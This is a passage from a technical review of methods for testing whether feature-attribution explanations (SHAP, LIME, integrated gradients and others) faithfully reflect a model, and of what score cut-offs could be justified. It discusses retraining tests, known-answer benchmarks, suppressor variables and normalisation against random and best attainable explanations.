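| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, SwinT | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

A value of zero means that the order of the scores does not help distinguish informative features from uninformative ones. This sets a minimum, but the method does not specify what level would be enough.

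The argument for the new test is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expect integrated gradients to rank first because of its theoretical basis, and take its first place on the smaller datasets as a sign that the test works. They also remove features by replacing them with the baseline values that integrated gradients uses, which gives that method an advantage. Hooker and colleagues had already tried keeping the top features instead of removing them, and found that all the methods then had similar results, so this version is poor at telling them apart.

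#### Blurring the attribution improves the result

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) raise a more basic objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They compared two random ways of removing pixels from bird photographs, neither of which depended on a model. The figures are the accuracy after retraining, so lower is better.

| Share of the image removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
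| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can reconstruct scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not the contents of a large missing rectangle. A random rectangle therefore does far better than random pixels in a removal test, although it contains no information about the model, and it would satisfy the rule that an attribution must beat random pixels.

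The same bias affects real methods. Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps with a standard filter that had no access to the model and so could not add information about it. The blurring still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The bias may also help explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels. A ROAR ranking is therefore hard to interpret unless the maps being compared are about equally smooth, and a cut-off would be even harder to defend.

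### Hiding which features are missing

Retraining has another weakness, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, explain with a simple case. A network has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so the test blanks it out. The retrained network can still answer perfectly, because the blank patch is where the object was. Accuracy doesn't fall, and the good attribution gets a bad result. With x′ for the altered image, M for the shape of the removed area, C for the class and I for shared information, they split what the retrained network can use into three terms:

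$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\,|\,M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\,|\,x')$$

The first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the shape. The third cancels the second if nobody can infer the shape from the altered image. When a test paints removed pixels in a special colour, the shape is visible, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full.

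Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), therefore replaces each removed pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removal harder to detect. They report that results then depend much less on whether the test removes the most or the least important pixels first, and that skipping the retraining makes no significant difference. Skipping it saves up to 99% of the computation.

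ROAD still favours smooth maps, even though it disguises the removed pixels. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring the maps improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than it improved the ROAR result. Cai and colleagues note that the estimated values also differ from the baseline that most attributions use. If a bank's letter explains how an applicant differs from a reference applicant, replacing her income with an estimate based on her debts would not test the letter's claim. ROAD ranks methods with much less computation than ROAR, but it doesn't provide a cut-off.

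### Fine-tuning once on random removals

ROAR requires training new networks for every attribution method, on images altered according to that method's attributions. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by fine-tuning a copy of the model once, on inputs with random parts removed. The test never removes more of an input than was removed during fine-tuning. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and fine-tuning removed at most 100. If an explanation selects 400 pixels as important, the test removes a random 100 of those 400 and measures how much accuracy falls.

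To check whether the test works, they took explanations from established methods and replaced growing shares of them with noise, which should make them steadily worse. They then checked whether each test recovered that order when it removed the top features. A score of −1 is perfect, and 1 means the test ranked the noisiest explanations best.

| Explanations and data | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
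|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, small photographs (CIFAR-100) | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| GradCAM, small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| GradCAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, film-review sentences | −1.00 | – | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity was the best test on images, though it was not perfect. On text, plain removal did just as well, and Zheng and colleagues recommend this simpler test for models that are robust to missing features.

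This result is compatible with the finding by Hase and colleagues that unnatural inputs are a serious problem for text, because it concerns the order of explanations, while theirs concerns the level of the measure. Training on removals can lower comprehensiveness by 24 points for good and bad explanations alike without changing their order. Plain removal may therefore be safe for a researcher who only wants to choose the better of two methods for text, but it is not safe for anyone who sets a cut-off.

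F-Fidelity can be used to suggest how long an explanation should be, though it gives no minimum for faithfulness. Zheng and colleagues prove that, if features fall into distinct tiers of importance and the explanation ranks them correctly, the measured drop grows with the length of the list until the list includes the whole top tier, and eventually shrinks as more features are added. The turning point is a natural place to end the list, but it depends on the ranking being correct, so it can't be used to check the ranking.

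### Removing words in proportion to their scores

Removing features partially also avoids drastic alterations. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, note that ordinary comprehensiveness also treats all the selected words alike. Two methods that both select "like" and "movie" get the same result, even if they rank the two words differently. Zhao and Aletras's soft sufficiency measure randomly keeps some of the numbers that represent each word and sets the rest to zero. The probability of keeping each number equals the word's score, so a word with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers. Soft comprehensiveness does the reverse, so the same word keeps about 20%.

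They judged the measures by how often each rated a real attribution above random scores for the same text. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases and the ordinary version in 39.4%. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. The soft versions did better, but these are poor results, since chance would give 50%. Ties count as failures, and both kinds of measure record any rise in the output as zero, which may produce many ties. Some of the real attributions may also have been no better than random.

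Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in the soft measures. A method that gives high scores to many words keeps more of the text, so the output changes less and its sufficiency looks better. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18 and DeepLIFT 20. Random scores duly beat every established method they tested, with a soft sufficiency of 0.132 against at most 0.089. (In this normalised version, higher is better.)

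Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to the same power, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words. For example, two words with scores of 0.64 and 0.36 have an average score of 0.5. To keep an expected 70% of the words, the test takes the square roots, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7. Huang and Chan repeat this for shares from 5% to 95% and use the area under the resulting curve.

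When the test controlled for the amount of text, random scores came last for sufficiency on both language models tested. For comprehensiveness, they still beat two of the eight attribution methods on one model and three on the other. On the dataset whose curves Huang and Chan discuss in detail, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept at least half the words. Huang and Chan can't say whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

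Even the corrected comprehensiveness has no fixed upper limit, because it divides the change in output by the change that a blank input would cause, and a damaged text can change the output more than a blank one. One model's values reached 2.4 on BoolQ but stayed below 0.9 on the other datasets. A cut-off on the average across datasets would therefore depend mostly on the BoolQ result, which alone moved Huang and Chan's own method from fourth of nine to first on that model.

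### An error tolerance for removals the model was trained on

The tests so far produce numbers that need a further argument before anyone can call them high enough. The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* starts instead from the size of error that a user can accept. In symbols, it requires for each removal

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

where Δ is the observed change in the output, $\hat\Delta$ the change that the scores predict, and ξ the tolerance. Its restriction to removals of a kind seen in training rules out unnatural inputs.

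The developers, a company called Guide Labs, built a language model, Steerling-8B, that meets this restriction. They trained it to generate text by filling in masked words, so it already processes a mask as a missing word. A word's score is how much the output drops when a mask replaces that word. The scores therefore predict the effect of removing any single word exactly, and the tolerance tests them only when several words are removed at once. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. But the method doesn't help a bank that already has a model and cannot retrain it.

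A tolerance is in the same units as the output, so a bank could derive it from its decisions. In the model where income and missed payments interact, the refused applicant has 56 points and the limit is 50. The Shapley scores predict that replacing her income with the reference value would bring her to 36 points, replacing her missed payments to 46, and replacing her debt to 54. These predictions are 14, 4 and 4 points from the limit. To be certain that each one is on the correct side, the bank needs a tolerance below 4 points. The explanation fails this test because two of its predictions are off by 10. It would pass with a tolerance of 10, but the bank could then promise only that a higher income would have changed the decision.

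Of the tests in this section, only this one has a cut-off that follows from how the explanation is used. It is also stricter than infidelity, which averages the errors, so a large one can go unnoticed. A bank could check every combination of removals for three features, but 300 words have far too many combinations, so it would have to test a random sample. If 300 random removals all stay within the tolerance, the bank can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such removals would exceed the tolerance.

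## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

To test whether the correlation and competing measures give good explanations good scores, researchers need cases where they already know the right explanation.

### Where known answers come from

One way to know the right explanation is to use a model simple enough to read. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Through the looking glass*, trained 35 such models on 14 tabular datasets. For decision trees, which sort each case by a series of questions, they took the features on the case's path through the tree as the true reasons. For linear models, they took the features with the largest coefficients. They compared these features with the ones that LIME, SHAP and two other methods identified. The features LIME identified were mostly correct, but it missed many of the true ones.

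Being able to read a model isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. As in the example of the two investments, coefficients and contributions can rank features in opposite orders, so scoring explanations against the coefficients would penalize SHAP for reporting contributions. Velmurugan and colleagues put all numeric features on the same scale, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

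Another source is synthetic data labelled by a known formula, but a model trained on such data may not use the formula. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the centre, so a faithful explanation would look wrong against the formula. They therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand. One has 17 layers and finds the dominant colour in an image by counting the pixels of each colour.

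Researchers can also plant a feature, such as a watermark, in real data, but a model may not use it if other features predict the class. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by reassigning the labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs predicts them. They then altered only the photographs with one of the new labels. A model that doesn't use the alteration will be right about half the time, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using it.

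### What correct explanations scored

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) applied four faithfulness measures to explanations they considered perfect. They trained decision trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses to predict a number that depended on the count of each shape. Each explanation gave positive scores to the few pixels the tree tested on its path to the prediction and zero to the rest. The table shows averages over 2,000 test images.

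| Measure | Value they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| AOPC, removing regions | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

They conclude that none of the measures is reliable enough for real use. This doesn't follow for AOPC, because its best possible value isn't necessarily 1.

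The explanations were probably also imperfect for a removal test. Their scores reflect how much each of the tree's questions reduced error on the training images, not how much one image's output depends on a pixel. Suppose one of the questions is whether a certain pixel is bright, and in this image that pixel is black. The pixel gets a positive score because the answer helped determine the output. But if the test removes pixels by turning them black, removing this one changes nothing. Such cases must be common on a black background, so the gap between 0.79 and 1 may be due to the scores as much as to the measure.

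Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the much lower values on textured images to unnatural inputs, since blackened pixels stand out against a texture. That is plausible, but the textured images also required a new tree, and the scores may predict the effects of removing pixels less well for that tree.

The study scored no wrong explanations, so it can't show whether a cut-off would separate them from right ones. Its results are still discouraging. On textured images, the faithfulness correlation had a standard deviation of 0.34. If the values follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.5 would reject about seven in ten of the supposedly correct explanations. A cut-off that accepted five in six would have to be just below zero, and random scores would pass it about half the time.

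The missing experiment would damage correct explanations by known amounts and check how far each measure's score falls. In *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, Moustafa proposes a check of this kind, using missing features, extra features and wrong rankings, but it tests a score that compares explanations directly with the correct one. Zheng and colleagues similarly added noise to explanations to test F-Fidelity, but they started from explanations of unknown quality.

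### Whether removal tests rank methods correctly

Zhang and colleagues' colour-counting network provides better evidence on the correlation. They ranked attribution methods by how well each matched the pixels the network used, then ranked them again with three removal tests. They also built a second version of the network that responds erratically to any colour outside its design, as a trained network might respond to unnatural inputs. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the true ranking.

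| Test | Ordinary version | Erratic version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |

Sensitivity-n, which correlates summed scores with output drops, came closest to the true ranking in both versions. This supports using the correlation to choose between methods, at least when removal doesn't produce unnatural inputs. The rankings cover only a few methods, so the figures are imprecise, and they don't show what level of correlation is good enough.

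Zhang and colleagues do use a cut-off, but they apply it to how well the attribution matches the truly relevant pixels. They require an F1 score of 0.5, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that it covers. They don't justify the number, and small choices can change whether a method passes. Integrated gradients passes when its baseline is the images' true background, a very dark grey, but fails when the baseline is black. LIME passes or fails depending on the software used to divide the image into regions.

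### Planted features in photographs and text

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models to distinguish similar species of birds after altering the photographs of one class, for example with a watermark, a blur or a shift in colour. About 70 of the models exceeded 95% accuracy. In these models, nearly all the attribution should fall on the altered region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. The methods were better at showing that a model had relied on the presence of a watermark than on its absence.

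Requiring nearly 100% may be too strict. Accuracy depends only on whether the model picks the right class, so a bird's feathers could lower the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.95 without changing its answer. A faithful explanation would then give the feathers some attribution. This objection applies less to the results for attention weights. In beer reviews with random labels, Zhou and colleagues changed every article to "the" in one class and "a" in the other. The model classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, yet the articles received 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

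In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They also made a second version that did so more reliably. The table shows how much of the attribution fell on the trigger word.

| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 8% | 100% |
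| Shapley sampling | 6% | 67% |
| LIME | 2% | 37% |
| Kernel SHAP | 1% | 14% |
| Integrated gradients | −1% | 4% |

The five methods rank in the same order on both versions, but a cut-off of 50% would reject all five on the first and accept two on the second. Feature ablation directly measures what happens when each word is removed, so its 8% on the first version suggests that the trigger word didn't fully control the output, and the "known" answer may have been wrong. That answer was more certain for the more reliable version, but the extra training also did more damage to its performance on other tasks, which made it less like an ordinary language model.

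### Synthetic tables

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated three tabular tasks with 20 features each, of which only five or six affected the labels. The linear task uses a weighted sum, the sparse task uses squares, products and waves of a few features, and the interaction task mostly uses products. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the true contributions.

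| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's own) | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

These values look low partly because of ties. In the linear task, 15 features have a true contribution of exactly zero, but a method applied to a trained network will usually give them small, unequal scores. Even if such a method ranks the five relevant features correctly and above all the others, its rank correlation is only 0.76, so a cut-off of 0.8 would reject it.

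The other problem is that Katakam judges explanations against the formula rather than the network. On the sparse and interaction tasks, the networks fitted all the training labels, including the random errors, but classified only about 85% of new cases correctly. They had probably learned to respond to some irrelevant features, in which case a faithful explanation should give those features some credit. Katakam's method multiplies the gradient by a filter that keeps only the patterns common across the training data, so it may do well here partly because it describes the formula better than it describes the network.

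Katakam also ran a retraining test on two real datasets, one on income and one on credit card defaults. The five methods were almost tied, with less than 0.01 between the best and worst areas under the accuracy curve. AGOP-IxG came last on the income data. The test ranked features by scores averaged over many cases, so it could miss large differences in the quality of individual explanations.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, derive the correct explanation from the trained model instead. For tables, they divide each feature's range into 100 steps, lower one feature by one step, and record the drop in output. Every altered case is still natural, and the explanation is correct even if the model learned the wrong formula. They tested nine methods on images, time series and tables and found significant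 limitations.

But a one-step change is a narrow definition of importance. In the formula for their table, the first feature contributes 0.5 × sin(πx/2), which is almost flat near x = 1. Lowering x from 1 by one step reduces this term by about 0.00006, while lowering it to zero reduces it by 0.5. DeepLIFT, which they ran with a baseline of zero, is designed to explain the second change, so the benchmark would penalise it for not explaining the first.

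### Features that help a model without predicting the target

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object to removal tests on other grounds. They describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure also rises with age, a model can diagnose the disease better by correcting for age. Age is a suppressor variable, which contains no information about the disease but helps the model cancel noise in another feature.

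Suppose a blood pressure reading is the sum of a disease signal and an age effect. The signal is 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and the age effect is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2. The two are independent, and half the patients are sick. A model that subtracts the age effect from the reading recovers the signal, so it is always right. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models (2025)* uses the same construction, with weights of 1 and −1 on the two features.

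Age alone predicts the disease no better than a coin toss. But if a test replaces the age effect with zero, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 67%. Accuracy is also 67% for the best model retrained on blood pressure alone. An explanation that gives age a substantial score therefore does better on both kinds of test.

Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature should get a significant score only if it is statistically associated with the target. Otherwise, people will draw false conclusions from the scores. If age gets a high score but is unrelated to a disease, a doctor who knows this might reject a good model, and a researcher might look for a link between age and the disease. In hiring, a high score for sex could mean that the model discriminates, or that it is removing the influence of sex from another feature. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients can all give suppressors significant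 scores. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables (2023)* adds that attribution methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders, which, unlike suppressors, are statistically associated with the target.

#### Faithful to the model, misleading about the world

The reply is that the score for age describes the model correctly. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables (2021)* separates a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target, and argues that a feature is important only if it has that relation. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' 2026 framework uses influence on the decision instead, so an explanation should show what the model relies on even if the model is wrong to rely on it. The score for age meets that standard because changing the recorded age while blood pressure stays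 the same changes the output.

Haufe and colleagues say of a similar example that intervening on the suppressor would leave the output unchanged. This is also true, because they mean a real change in the suppressor, such as a patient getting older. Her blood pressure then rises too, and the model subtracts the increase. A removal test changes only the age on her record, as if the hospital had entered the wrong date of birth, so it doesn't show what would happen if she were older.

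Raising the cut-off can't resolve this. The example's model is linear, so one set of attribution scores, which includes a score for age, predicts the effect of every removal exactly. If a bank's model used a suppressor in the same way, a correlation of 1 would support telling an applicant that a different entry for that feature would have changed the model's score for her, but not that the feature makes people more likely to default.

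### From simple models to large ones

Velmurugan and colleagues warn that a method faithful on simple models may not be faithful on complicated ones. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues use their networks only to find failures. A method that fails in a controlled setting may be unreliable elsewhere, but passing is only weak evidence that it is reliable elsewhere.

Even a method's failures on one network may not carry over to another. Lee and colleagues built small networks by hand for several tabular tasks, then trained ordinary networks on the same data. When some features could cancel the effect of others, integrated gradients had an average squared error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained one. When features interacted, the errors were 0.000 and 0.084. Some of the error on trained networks may arise because they didn't learn the task exactly. If results change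 this much between two small networks on the same task, an average of 0.79 from decision trees can't provide a cut-off for a language model.

Some of the problems depend less on model size. A mismatch between baselines can mislead a test even when the model is linear. Suppressors are a property of the data, so a model of any size that makes full use of the data has a reason to rely on them. Software errors are another example. Lee and colleagues found that a widely used library applied one step of DeepLIFT to the wrong output, which produced an average error of 62.9 on one of their tasks. Correcting the step reduced the error to zero.

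Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers train a test model that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it. The test model can be the same kind as the real one, which avoids much of the gap between simple and large models. A bank could copy its loan records, assign the outcomes at random, add a field that reveals the new outcome, and train its usual kind of model on the result. If the explanations don't rank that field first, the bank shouldn't use the method for its letters. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because the test model relies on one obvious field, while the real one combines many weaker signals.

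## Cut-offs set against random and best attainable explanations

Although nobody knows the right explanation for a bank's real model, the bank can use its test to score random explanations and the best possible one, then see where its own explanation falls between them. A fixed cut-off such as 0.5 ignores both reference points, so it can be impossible to meet on one model and trivial on another.

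### Sampling error

A correlation computed from randomly drawn subsets is only an estimate of the value that all possible subsets would give. *VARSHAP* (2025), for example, used 100 subsets of six features. Suppose such a test gives r = 0.5. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate margin of error, where N is the number of subsets:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-3}}$$

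Here z is 0.549 and its standard error is 0.102, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.350 to 0.748. Converting back gives an interval of 0.34 to 0.63 for the correlation. With 1,000 subsets, it would be 0.45 to 0.55.

With 100 subsets, as in the tests on photographs, a correlation must exceed about 0.2 to be distinguishable from zero, but with 1,000 subsets about 0.06 is enough. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half a percent of the variance in the output drops. With enough subsets, almost any explanation that isn't completely worthless will have a correlation significantly above zero, so significance is no evidence that an explanation is good enough.

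The approximation assumes that the draws are independent and that the summed scores and the drops roughly follow a joint normal distribution. It works poorly if most drops are zero and a few are large. It also accounts only for random variation in the draws, not for the choice of baseline value or subset size.

Removal curves also have sampling error when a test computes only some of their steps. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, prove a limit on this error. If the curve stays between 0 and 1 and the test uses 100 randomly chosen steps, the estimated area under the curve is within 0.14 of the true area at least 95% of the time.

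Drawing more subsets can't make up for having few features. In a model without interactions, the correlation over all subsets of a given size equals the correlation over single features. With ten features, random scores therefore have a correlation above 0.63 or below −0.63 about one time in twenty, however many subsets the test uses. A bank that drew 1,000 subsets could call a correlation of 0.06 significant, although more than four in ten random explanations would exceed it. A fairer test compares the explanation's correlation with those of random explanations instead of with zero.

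### Beating random explanations

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) counts an explanation as faithful only if masking its top words hurts the model's performance more than masking random words does. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) measures the area between the performance curves for these two kinds of masking, which is negative where the explanation does worse than random.

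Recent applied work also compares explanations with a random baseline. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) measures the gap from random order on each of 30 sales series and tests whether the average gap differs from zero. For satellite image reconstruction, *Interventional Analysis of Evidence Faithfulness in Generative Cloud Removal* (2026) compares the AOPC for top-ranked and random parts of the input under the same replacement rule. Both designs test whether a method beats chance on average, which is weak evidence about any single explanation.

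#### A test for each explanation

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, test single explanations of language models. They keep only the words that an explanation ranks highest, usually the top 20%, and compute the share of the model's original score that remains:

$$\text{retained score} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and gives an empty input 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" kept, the probability is 0.72, so the retained score is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. They then compute the retained score for 50 random word sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats. The p-value, which estimates how often a random set would do at least as well, is

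$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{50 + 1}$$

The explanation in the example wins 46 times out of 50, which Basu and Chakraborty call strong faithfulness. But the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10, so the result fails the usual 5% test. The explanation would have needed 49 wins to pass.

The phrase may be too short for a convincing result. Five words form only ten pairs, so about one random pair in ten will be the explanation's own pair and tie with it. Even the best pair would beat only about 45 of 50 random pairs.

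Testing many explanations creates the opposite risk, because some will pass by luck. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports more than 30 tests, of which two had a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce.

Basu and Chakraborty's results for BERT, an older language model, show how uninformative an unadjusted score can be. The table gives average sufficiency (higher is better in this version of the measure) and the share of texts on which the explanation was significantly better than a random one.

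| Data | Method | Sufficiency | Texts significantly better than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | LIME | 0.617 | 11.4% |
| Short film reviews | Integrated gradients | 0.492 | 0% |
| Short film reviews | Attention | 0.398 | 0% |
| Long film reviews | Gradient | 0.519 | 57.4% |
| Long film reviews | Attention | 0.385 | 33.2% |
| Sentence pairs | LIME | 0.450 | 0% |

Attention weights have almost the same sufficiency on short and long reviews, but they do significantly better than random words only on the long ones. With a sufficiency cut-off of 0.4, attention would fail on long reviews and LIME would pass on sentence pairs, although LIME never did significantly better than random on those pairs.

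The zeros may be partly an artefact of the significance test. With the 100 random sets used for BERT, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the table includes the correction for multiple tests that Basu and Chakraborty describe, either at least 50 of the 500 texts count as significant or none do. The explanation could therefore have beaten every random set on as many as 49 texts, and the table would still report 0%.

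#### Bands at 60% and 40%

Basu and Chakraborty average the win rates over a whole dataset and label the result faithful if it is above 60%, random if it is between 40% and 60%, and anti-faithful (worse than random) if it is below 40%. The random band is wider than sampling error requires. The confidence intervals they report extend about 2 to 6 points on either side, so a win rate of 57% would usually be distinguishable from 50%.

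They tested seven language models on four English tasks with two attribution methods. When they deleted the words that weren't kept, 18 of the 56 combinations had a win rate below 50%, and they describe all 18 as anti-faithful. But only two were below 40%, and the other 16 fall in the band they themselves define as random. A win also requires a strictly higher score, so ties pull the average for random explanations below 50%. The result is good evidence that many explanations are no better than chance, but weaker evidence that a third of them are worse than chance.

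The replacement rule can matter more than the width of the bands. Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations of the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention had a win rate of 86.4% when they deleted words, but only 42.6% when they replaced the words with others taken from different texts. The gradient's win rate hardly changed (83.7% and 83.4%), so it beat attention only under the second rule.

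This drop is an extreme case. In 21 comparisons for attention on short texts, the median gap between the rules was 1.7 points, and one model's win rate on the same task was 77.3% under one rule and 77.5% under the other. The drop still counts against Basu and Chakraborty's argument that a comparison with random words, altered in the same way, cancels the effects of unnatural inputs. Those effects cancel only if they are about the same for the explanation's words as for random ones. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results under both rules. A cut-off could go further and require an explanation to pass under each.

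The result also depends on the explanation's length. For GPT-2 on German texts, attention's win rate rose from 47.2% with the top 10% of words to 66.6% with the top half, moving it from the random band to the faithful one. The random sets must also resemble the explanation in form, or something like Song and colleagues' random rectangles would pass.

### The best attainable score

An explanation can fail a fixed cut-off even when no better one exists. In the credit model that adds 4 to the log-odds of default only when history and credit use are both bad, the Shapley scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the effects of removing two factors at a time, which is the highest correlation any scores can reach.

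One can check this with a least-squares regression that predicts each drop from which factors the test removed, because its coefficients are the scores whose sums have the highest possible correlation with the drops. Here the regression's predictions equal the summed Shapley scores plus a constant of 1.33, so the Shapley scores also reach that highest correlation. It is below 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.7 would reject every possible attribution.

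This method needs many more subsets than features. With 100 subsets and 150,528 pixel values, some set of scores would almost always fit the drops perfectly, so the best attainable correlation would be 1 for nearly any model.

#### Normalised AOPC

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, study the same problem for removal curves. They work out the lowest and highest possible AOPC for four small models whose features all equal 1. (Their version averages only over the removals, without the zero drop at the start.)

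| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 if a or b is present, plus 0.3 if c or d is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 if a and b are present, plus 0.3 if c and d are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The first two models are linear, so their correct attributions are known, but those attributions score 0.75 and 0.90. The second model's score is higher because the model relies mostly on one feature, so removing that feature first causes most of the drop at once. The last two models differ only in how their features interact. A cut-off of 0.62 would reject the best explanation of the third model and accept the worst explanation of the fourth.

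Language models differ in the same way. On short business reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

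Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, which is feasible only for short texts, since 12 words already have 479 million orders. For longer texts, beam search approximates the limits. It builds the order one word at a time, tries every remaining word at each step, and keeps only the few most promising partial orders. Keeping five was enough on most datasets, and a text of 100 words took about a minute. News articles required keeping 1,000, perhaps because some words matter only when removed together. If the search misses the best order, the upper limit is too low and the explanation looks better than it is.

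Normalising changed the ranking of models but barely changed the ranking of methods. On news articles, Kendall's rank correlation between the comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalising was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. For sufficiency on long business reviews, it was 0.47 and 0.97. Two methods share the same limits on any single input, so normalising can change their order only when scores are averaged over several inputs. A data scientist choosing between LIME and SHAP for one model can therefore usually skip normalising.

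#### Where random explanations fall on the scale

A normalised score of zero corresponds to the worst possible order, so a random order scores well above zero. For a model without interactions, random orders average exactly 0.5, because the scores of an order and its reverse add up to 1. A normalised score of 0.5 may therefore be no better than chance.

A more informative scale would put random explanations at 0% and the best attainable one at 100%. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, report the figures needed for this scale for a model that classifies short film reviews. They used beam search to find explanations with high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages.

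| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Share of the distance from random to best |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 21% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 59% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 75% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 89% |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 100% |

A gradient explanation beats random here but covers only a fifth of the distance from random to the best attainable explanation, so a test against chance alone would be too lenient. Whether 75% is enough depends on how much the remaining errors would harm the people who use the explanation. The upper end can also be too high if the search exploits unnatural inputs, as Hase and colleagues suspected their search did. Good explanations would then look further from the best than they are.

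### When the measure becomes the target

Zhou and Shah ask why anyone should use LIME instead of searching for the explanation with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency, if these two measures capture the quality of an explanation. Their search was also slightly faster than LIME. The usual objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. According to *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), a score validated on existing systems may not reflect quality in later systems built to raise it.

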